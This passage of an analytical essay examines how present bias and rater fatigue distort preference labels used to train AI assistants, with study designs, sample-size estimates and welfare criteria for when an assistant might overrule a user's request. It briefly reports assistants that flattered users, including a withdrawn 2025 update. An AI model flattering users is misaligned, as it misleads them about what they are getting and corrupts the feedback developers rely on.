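Suppose she asks for $3 in advance, and on the day she asks for $2, $3 or $7 equally often. Her average price on the day is $4, so β is 0.75. A time-consistent student with the same prices on the day would have asked for $4 in advance.

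An experimenter who saw only one day would calculate a β of 1.5 (3/2), 1 (3/3) or 0.43 (3/7). Even the average of the three, 0.98, is misleading. Strack and Taubinsky show that the right summary is the harmonic mean, 3/(1/1.5 + 1/1 + 1/0.43) = 0.75, which is the same as averaging her prices before dividing.

Yes-or-no answers to one fixed offer would be much less informative. If the experimenter offered $3.50, the present-biased student would accept in advance and again on two days out of three, so she would mostly keep to her plan. The time-consistent student would refuse in advance, because she wants $4, but then accept on two days out of three. She would usually change her mind, and would seem to have become more patient.

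Projection bias is still a concern, but assigning states at random deals with it here too. In this example, the true costs on the three kinds of day are $1.50, $2.25 and $5.25, which average $3. With an α of 0.5, the student would ask for $2.25 in advance if she named her price on the easiest kind of day, and β would seem to be 0.56. On the hardest kind, she would ask for $4.13, and β would seem to be 1.03. The advance prices average $3 again if the experimenter collects them equally often on all three kinds of day.

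The formula gives the right β only if the two versions are equally useful later. If the hard version were worth $1 more to her in the long run, she would ask for $1 less each time, or $2 in advance and an average of $3 on the day, and β would come out at 0.67. The gap between the two prices would still be $1, so the experimenter could still conclude that she was present-biased, but not by how much.

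Economists usually collect such prices with a list of possible payments and carry out one line at random. Each line then has a small chance of counting, which may weaken temptation. A study could instead make each student a single offer that is certain to count, and vary the offer across students. The average price is then the sum of the shares of students who refuse $0, $1, $2 and so on. In the example, everyone refuses $0 and $1, two-thirds refuse $2, a third refuse each offer from $3 to $6, and nobody refuses $7, so the average price is $4. If the offers stopped at $4, the total would be only $3.33 and β would seem to be 0.9.

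### Costs and signs of failure

The crossed design would need about 250 students for each timing, or 500 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 56% to 44% in the share choosing the easy answer. Paying each student $20 an hour for four hours would cost $40,000. But that drop assumes a β of 0.5, which is lower than most experiments have found. With a β of 0.83 and no differences in state, the share would fall only from 44% to 40%, and the study would need about 4,400 students and $350,000.

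If prices varied from day to day as much as in the example, and the advance price were already known precisely, about 80 students who each named one price on the day could reveal a β of 0.83. A β of 0.95 would take about 900 students. Both figures are minimums because real students also differ from one another. Single yes-or-no offers would need a larger sample because a choice contains less information than a price.

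Several results would show that the pricing study had gone wrong:

- Students who read the hard version do better or worse on the quiz than those who read the easy one. The versions are then not equally useful.
- Tired and rested students choose differently between two payments that both arrive months later. Money would then be an unreliable measure, because its value changes with tiredness. Libedinsky and colleagues' finding that lack of sleep left choices about delayed money unchanged makes this less likely for tiredness than for hunger.
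- Many students refuse even the largest offer, so the average price is too low and β too high.
- Eye tracking shows that students take the payment but skim the hard version. Their prices then don't reflect the effort of reading it.
- Students drop out between sessions, especially after the tedious hour. This is avoidable. In the typing experiment by de Oliveira, students received $10 at the first session and $55 at the second, and only 3 of 220 failed to return.

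A survey would also be a poor substitute for binding choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people named urgency as their main reason for wanting an AI's help with an email, but urgency did not predict which emails they preferred help with. Students who only describe what they would want next week, or explain why they chose the short answer, may be just as wrong.

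### Cheaper checks on existing labels

Developers can learn something about raters' states from records they already have, but they cannot estimate β from any record of immediate ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets usually contain the prompt, both answers and the label, often the time, and sometimes a code for the rater. Workload, breaks and earlier assignments are usually missing. They suggest checking whether labels drift within a session or change suddenly when a company revises its guidelines. Their hypothesis would be weaker if labels stayed stable after accounting for topic, model version and guideline changes.

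For the question about short answers, the developer would check whether raters choose the shorter answer more often the longer they have worked. The items need to arrive in random order, as the Swedish nurses' calls did. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, random order made any drift in an annotator's standards affect all groups of papers alike, so comparisons between groups were safer than overall rates.

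Speed is a poor sign of fatigue, since the students Abdulmumin and colleagues studied had mostly sped up before their agreement fell. Their runs of identical labels were more informative, growing from an average of about 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches. Preference labels make this test cleaner. If the developer randomly puts each answer on the left or right, a rater who judges each pair separately will produce runs of "left" or "right" that average two labels, so longer runs suggest that the rater has stopped reading.

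Attention checks, which are questions with an obvious answer, catch only some of these raters. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* describes an image labeler who was nearly perfect for about 120 images, then got sharply worse, and passed 6 of 10 checks. Another, who declined more gradually, passed 8 of 10.

Repeated items are the most useful addition, but the study needs enough of them to measure agreement precisely. The 68% agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes from 75 comparisons, so the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. Reducing it to 3 points would take more than 900 repeats.

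With 1,000 repeats, a developer could also run a small experiment on tiredness. Raters would see each pair once in the first half hour of a shift and once in the last half hour of a shift on another day. A random half of the pairs would appear in the late slot first. At 68% agreement, about 320 labels would change. If tiredness made no difference, about 160 of those changes would favor the shorter answer at the end of the shift, and a count of 180 or more would be unlikely.

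## Which preference an assistant should follow

Developers should remove the effect of a rater's tiredness from the labels, but an assistant may be right to adapt to a user's. Suppose a paid rater at the end of a long shift compares two explanations written for a student and prefers the shorter one because he is tired. His label reflects his own state, not the student's. A developer could prevent this by shortening shifts, or correct for it using the difference between early and late labels. When the student herself is tired, a long explanation takes her more effort to read, which may be a good reason to give her a short one.

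The assistant should take her tiredness into account that night, but her approval of a short answer should not carry over to other occasions. If she clicks thumbs-up at eleven because she is exhausted, and the developer pools her click with everyone else's, the assistant learns to give shorter answers at three in the afternoon too.

Most positions that economists and AI researchers have taken imply that an assistant should give the short answer to a student who is tired and has no present bias. These positions differ on whether it should do the same for a rested student who asks for the short answer only because the effort of reading is immediate.

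### Judging by β = 1

Economists disagree on how to judge the welfare of people whose preferences are inconsistent over time. O'Donoghue and Rabin favor "long-run utility," the present-bias formula with β set to 1. By this measure, the full explanation is worth 8 − 6 = 2 to the rested student, instead of the −0.4 given by her β of 0.7, so she should get it.

The criterion corrects the weight she gives the exam but takes her state as it is, so it doesn't always favor her afternoon plan. If she is tired at eleven and the effort has risen to 8.4, the long-run value is 8 − 8.4 = −0.4, and the short answer is right whatever she planned.

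An older approach treats the person at each moment as a separate self and calls a change an improvement only if it leaves no self worse off. Suppose the student has five nights to study before the exam, and studying on any night lowers her utility by 6 that night and raises it by 8 later. Deciding one night at a time, she skips all five. But if she had to choose on the first night between studying every night and never studying, she would value studying every night at −0.4 + 4 × 1.4 = 5.2, so she would choose it even when most tempted to skip. She would prefer no program only on the fifth night, when there are no later nights to gain from. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that the two approaches frequently agree, and they expect long-run utility to be the best single criterion.

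One could argue that the student's view from a distance should count for more than her view at eleven, because distance may protect her from temptation. One could also argue the reverse, because people may appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) present both arguments in *Beyond Revealed Preference* and conclude that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy."

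They also offer a partial defense of the long-run criterion. If we count only decisions that settle a whole course of action at once, the best plan is the one the person would choose at the start. That plan gives extra weight only to the first period, so if the period is short, the result is close to setting β to 1. But nobody can choose the past, so choices can't show how much the student on the fifth night cares about the first four. The defense therefore rests on missing information about her later views, not on evidence that her first view is wiser.

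Anyone who applies the criterion also has to know what people like. O'Donoghue and Rabin worry that economists are too quick to attribute behavior to present bias. They write that differences in how much people smoke are far more likely to come from differences in taste, prices or peer pressure. A developer who sets β to 1 still has to find out how many requests for short answers come from people who simply like short answers.

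### Overruling choices only for demonstrated errors

Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, one option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If she sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other when both are available, the rule does not rank them.

To apply this, an analyst has to separate what a person chooses from the circumstances in which she chooses it. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else made the decision for her. A car's color would stay the same, so it is part of the option, whereas the moment of choosing concerns the chooser. They treat timing and wording as mere circumstances but count hunger as a state that matters for welfare.

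By the same test, the student's fatigue is part of the outcome, because she would still be tired while reading if the assistant chose for her. She can therefore want the full explanation when rested and the short one when tired without contradicting herself. Her preferences conflict only if she wants, in advance, the full explanation for a night when she will be rested, and then asks for the short one that night. In that case the rule allows either answer.

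Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice if there was evidence that the person had misunderstood her options, for example through inattention, faulty memory or a wrong forecast. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. The rule can also discard plans, such as one the student made without realizing how tired she would be.

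In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim (2016) distinguishes mistakes about what an option will lead to from mistakes about which outcomes one cares about. Suppose a woman prefers bananas to apples and apples to pears. She picks a yellow box because she thinks it holds bananas, but it holds pears. She is wrong about what is in the box but not about which fruit she prefers. Bernheim argues that behavioral economics has found many errors of the first kind but has never shown that people make the second.

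This distinction helps developers interpret ratings of flattering assistants. Some people in the experiments described these assistants as objective, so they were mistaken about what they were getting, and a developer has grounds to discount their ratings. But if the student knows exactly what studying would do for her exam and still wants the evening off, then under Bernheim's rule, the assistant has no reason to overrule her.

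The rule does not always rank the options, and Bernheim leaves such conflicts open. If the price someone would accept for an object ranges from $3 to $5 depending on how the question is put, he concludes that it is worth between $3 and $5 to her. A policy analyst can report that range, but an assistant has to send an answer. The rule does exclude any answer that the student would not choose over the others at any hour, such as a padded or confusing one. It allows both of the remaining answers, so the assistant can give her the one she asked for without violating it. In practice, the rule amounts to doing what users ask unless there is evidence of a mistake.

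### Following the request

Sugden (2018), in *Paternalism and Entrepreneurship*, defends serving the preferences people have when they act. He imagines planning on Friday to spend a sunny Saturday on chores, then waking up and going to the beach instead. A café there still has crab sandwiches because the owner saw the forecast and bought extra crab for people who would come on impulse. If she had relied on her customers' Friday plans, she would have run out.

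Behavioral economists often describe a person as a far-sighted Planner in conflict with an impulsive Doer, and side with the Planner. Sugden instead thinks of a person as all of her Doers over time. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, he argues that the preferences she will act on later are hers too, even if she would not choose to have them now. On this view, an assistant that holds the student to her afternoon plan favors one of two equally genuine versions of her.

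In a small economic model, a consumer has one unit of wine and one unit of money, which stands for everything else, to use over two periods. In the first period, he gives money three times the weight of wine and expects to keep doing so. In the second, he gives wine three times the weight of money. If he can trade only with people like himself, he consumes half a unit of each in each period. If traders instead foresee his change of taste, buy wine early, sell it back later, and compete until they make no profit, he consumes a quarter of a unit of wine and three-quarters of a unit of money in the first period, and the reverse in the second. His consumption in each period then suits his tastes at the time better, but the overall result is worse by the preferences he planned with.

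In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, Sugden (2016) mainly criticizes *Nudge*, a book by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The book recommends presenting options in ways that steer people toward choices that are better by their own judgment, without removing any option. Sugden objects that it gives no independent way to identify errors. Thaler and Sunstein infer from high rates of obesity that people must be reasoning badly about food, without showing where their reasoning fails. A developer who assumes that students who skipped the long explanation must have been tempted makes the same unsupported inference.

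Sugden makes an exception for people who recognize their own failures of self-control. Thaler once noticed that his dinner guests were filling up on cashews and took the bowl away, and they thanked him. Sugden accepts that these guests wanted Thaler's help. He would not say the same of a man who eats fatty food for years believing it is harmless, because that man is not acting against his own judgment. An assistant can sometimes recognize the first kind of case from what a user types. If a student writes that she knows she ought to work through the problem but wants only the answer, her message gives evidence of temptation that a preference label would not.

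Sunstein (2017), in a comment on Sugden's article, replies that whether people want such help is an empirical question, and that evidence from many countries shows they do. When it is unclear what people want, he suggests asking about their welfare directly or looking at what informed people choose. Sugden stands by his claim that *Nudge* switches between two meanings of "as judged by themselves": what people would choose if they made no errors, and what they acknowledge wanting. General approval of nudges also doesn't settle the student's case. People who answer a survey are usually not facing the temptation in question, so their answers are also judgments made away from it.

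A different problem arises if the assistant helped create the preference it is following. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people's wants, goals and values form partly through interaction with technology, including AI. For example, an assistant that has given a student brief answers every night for a year may be one reason the student no longer has patience for long explanations.

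Sugden considers a similar case at Chicago's O'Hare airport, where the smell of cinnamon buns tempts travelers away from a fruit stand. He regards the smell as just another nudge, objectionable only to someone who has already decided that the Planner's preferences are the true ones. That reply is reasonable for a bun stand, which travelers soon leave behind, but less convincing for an assistant that someone consults every day, because its influence can build up over time.

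### Preferences when the consequences arrive

Read and van Leeuwen assume that the preferences that matter are those people will have when the consequences of their choice occur. If an office worker will be hungry when her snack comes, her preference when hungry should count, even if she has just eaten when she orders. This standard handles projection bias well, since people who follow it ignore a state that will have passed.

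Which preference to follow is less clear when the consequences arrive at different times. A chocolate bar tastes good immediately but may affect health years later. Only about 17% of the office workers took fruit on the day, but their preference that day cannot decide the matter alone if later health is also a consequence. The student likewise feels the effort at eleven and the benefit in the exam. If each part counts at the value it has when it arrives, the full explanation is worth 8 − 8.4 on a tired night and 8 − 6 on a rested one, the same values the long-run criterion gives.

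It would be better to ask her about the effort right after she reads the explanation and about the benefit after the exam than to ask about both after the exam. By then she may underestimate how tired she was and regret a short answer that was right for her. Her regret is therefore weak evidence that the answer was wrong, unless she has learned something new about its quality. Someone would still have to decide how to compare her reports of effort and benefit.

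### Rules that users set for themselves

In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that every provider offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at users' long-term well-being. Users could choose among a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. The coach would briefly explain its objections in terms of users' own goals, and users could always overrule it. Tasks such as coding and summarizing would keep the ordinary objective.

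A choice of mode does not prove which preference is truly hers. Bernheim and Rangel argue that people have to make such choices before the tempting moment, so the choices show only what someone wants ahead of time, and whether that preference should prevail is the point in dispute. Using another choice to settle the dispute would require yet another, and so on indefinitely.

But the assistant may not need such proof. In the core cases of paternalism, as Sugden describes them, someone acts as another person's guardian without an invitation. A student who has asked for a coach has given that invitation, much as Thaler's guests gave their thanks. The assistant can therefore push back without claiming to know her true preference.

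If she can switch off the coach at eleven, present bias will lead her to do so just when the coach would help, but without any way to switch it off, she is stuck with it when she is exhausted. One solution would be to let changes to its rule take effect the next day. When she decides about tomorrow night, nothing is immediate, so present bias can't reverse her judgment. She would then drop the rule only if she expected it to be bad for her on average.

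She could allow herself a fixed number of exceptions for tired nights. If she is usually tired one night in four, that would be seven or eight a month. She might waste them early in the month, but she couldn't make every night an exception. This resembles the rule Amador and colleagues derived for savers, which sets a minimum amount to save and leaves some freedom above it.

Such rules would not reach everyone who might benefit. People who are unaware of their present bias have no reason to choose a coach, and in the Berkeley work experiment hardly anyone would pay for a binding commitment. Anderson and colleagues also concede that an opt-in mode can still be paternalistic, because defaults and labels steer people. For example, a developer who calls one mode "growth" and the other "quick answers" influences which one people choose.

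### Long-term well-being as a stated aim

After withdrawing its flattering update in 2025, OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) argue for a broader change. They write that developers rely too heavily on what users like in the moment, and that this can harm users' thinking, relationships, emotional health and sense of agency. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI raised productivity at first but gradually eroded expertise.

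Denton and colleagues also warn against measuring long-term benefit by whether people keep coming back. Recommendation systems moved from counting clicks to predicting "long-term value," but platforms mostly defined that value as continued use. A student who can no longer solve problems without her assistant would count as a success by that measure. Denton and colleagues ask developers to say whose welfare they are pursuing, over what period and by which values, but do not want to replace users' immediate preferences with one fixed idea of welfare.

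Nobody has measured the long-run preference that such proposals rely on. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that diaries and repeated surveys are hard to scale, that an assistant's effect is hard to separate from other influences on people's lives, and that results usually come too late to shape the model. Even perfect records of what happened would not be enough to measure the preference. They could show that the full explanation raised the student's exam mark by five points, but not how many points she would give up for a free evening.

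Anderson and colleagues suggest using established questionnaires on life satisfaction and well-being. They also propose signals that are easier to collect, such as whether a reply offers emotional support without endorsing what the user believes. With more data, developers could train models to predict how a conversation will turn out, or compare whole conversations by how much users later regret them.

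These measures could make assistants better, but they would substitute for the missing preference rather than reveal it. A developer who relies on them gives people what scores well on a chosen measure of well-being instead of what they want on reflection, and has to defend that choice to users who disagree. Anderson and colleagues reply that developers already train on substitutes such as engagement, which affect people's lives without anyone checking how. That is a good reason to measure long-term outcomes, but it doesn't show that any particular measure should override a request.

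The objection does not affect every position equally. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden puts people's opportunities before their welfare, so he does not need to measure welfare. Bernheim and Rangel's rule requires evidence of specific errors, which is easier to collect. For example, an assistant that doesn't know the student's β could still check whether she knows what the exam covers.

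Another option is to borrow from the law on fiduciary duty, which often requires doctors, lawyers and financial advisers to act with loyalty and care toward the people who rely on them. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, explain that loyalty can mean either following instructions or serving the person's best interests. They doubt that many people can judge another person's best interests, or even their own. But the designer of an AI system has to consider only the user's interests in a particular role, and in some fields the law already defines what a reasonable person in that role would want. A tutoring assistant could go by what a reasonable student wants from a tutor. That would avoid estimating anyone's β, but a standard based on the typical student wouldn't identify the nights when a particular student is exhausted.

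### When the cause is unknown

An assistant often has to answer without knowing why someone wants the easy answer. In the earlier example, a tired user and a present-biased user gave identical labels. By the long-run criterion, the easy answer is worth 0.25 more than the full explanation to the tired user and 0.5 less to the present-biased one. If p is the chance that the user is present-biased, the easy answer's average advantage is

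0.25 × (1 − p) − 0.5 × p = 0.25 − 0.75p

This is positive only if p is below one-third. The present-biased user would lose twice as much as the tired user would gain, so the assistant needs to be more than two-thirds sure that the user is tired.

Her request doesn't make either explanation more likely, because both users choose the easy answer 56% of the time. Signs of tiredness, such as the late hour or a remark about a long day, are more useful.

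Many users will be somewhat tired and somewhat biased. For those who give the same labels, θ = 0.25 + 1.5β, so the easy answer's long-run advantage, θ − 1.5, equals 1.5β − 1.25. This is positive if β is above 0.83, which is Augenblick and Rabin's estimate for unpleasant work. The meta-analysis of work experiments found higher values, which would favor the easy answer, while Reddinger's much lower figure would strongly favor the full one. The present disagreement about β is therefore large enough to reverse the decision in this example. The example can't settle what a real assistant should do, because its values are invented and people who ask for easy answers may be more biased than average.

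The calculation also assumes that the long-run criterion is right. If the assistant should follow requests instead, the present-biased user gains 0.25 as well. A developer who is unsure could give the long-run criterion a weight of q and deference to requests a weight of 1 − q. The easy answer is then better whenever p × q is below one-third, so if q is one-half, it is better for any p below two-thirds. This weighting is crude, since Sugden does not measure welfare, but it shows that doubts about the criterion favor giving people what they ask for.

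The assistant can also do something other than choose for her. The table shows the average gain from each policy, compared with always giving the full explanation:

| Policy | p = 20% | p = 40% | p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the easy answer | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| Show both and let her pick one | 0.06 | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Ask whether she is tired, if everyone answers truthfully | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
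| Ask, if half of present-biased users say they are tired | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

Showing both answers does not separate the two users, because each picks the easy answer 56% of the time. The policy therefore has 56% of the gain or loss from giving everyone the easy answer. It is never the best choice when the assistant could instead give everyone the easy answer or give everyone the full explanation.

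Asking helps because only the tired user should get the easy answer. But the question is a nuisance, especially late at night. Even if everyone answers truthfully, asking is worth at most 0.17, when p is one-third. Users may also be wrong about themselves. If every present-biased user sincerely says she is tired, asking is no better than giving everyone the easy answer.

A mistake does less harm if the choice is reversible. Benthall and Shekman give the example of an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a while in case the user deleted them by accident. An assistant could similarly give the short answer now and save the full explanation for later. If a present-biased user recovered half of her loss this way, the easy answer would be the better choice whenever p is below one-half, instead of only below one-third.

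She may not recover that much. The tired student can read the explanation the next day, when it takes her less effort. But for the present-biased student, reading takes immediate effort whenever she opens the link, so she may keep putting it off. The assistant could instead ask her in the afternoon to set a time for reading, and offer to apply, at that time, a rule she has chosen for herself.

Both errors harm users, but developers mostly see only one. An exhausted student who gets a long explanation can complain at once. If the assistant gives a short answer to a present-biased student, she may click thumbs-up and then do worse in an exam that the developer never hears about. A developer that relies on immediate feedback will therefore end up with an assistant that gives too many easy answers, even if the developer wants to treat the two errors equally.

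A policy that is right on average can also harm a minority. If 30% of users are present-biased, giving everyone the easy answer produces an average gain of 0.025, but those users lose 0.5 each while the other 70% gain 0.25 each. If present bias were a lasting trait, the same people would lose every time. The low correlations between people's revisions in the work experiment suggest that the losers might change from one occasion to the next, but those data cover only two rounds of dull tasks. A developer could reduce the losses by letting users choose a coach, but this wouldn't help those who don't know they need one.
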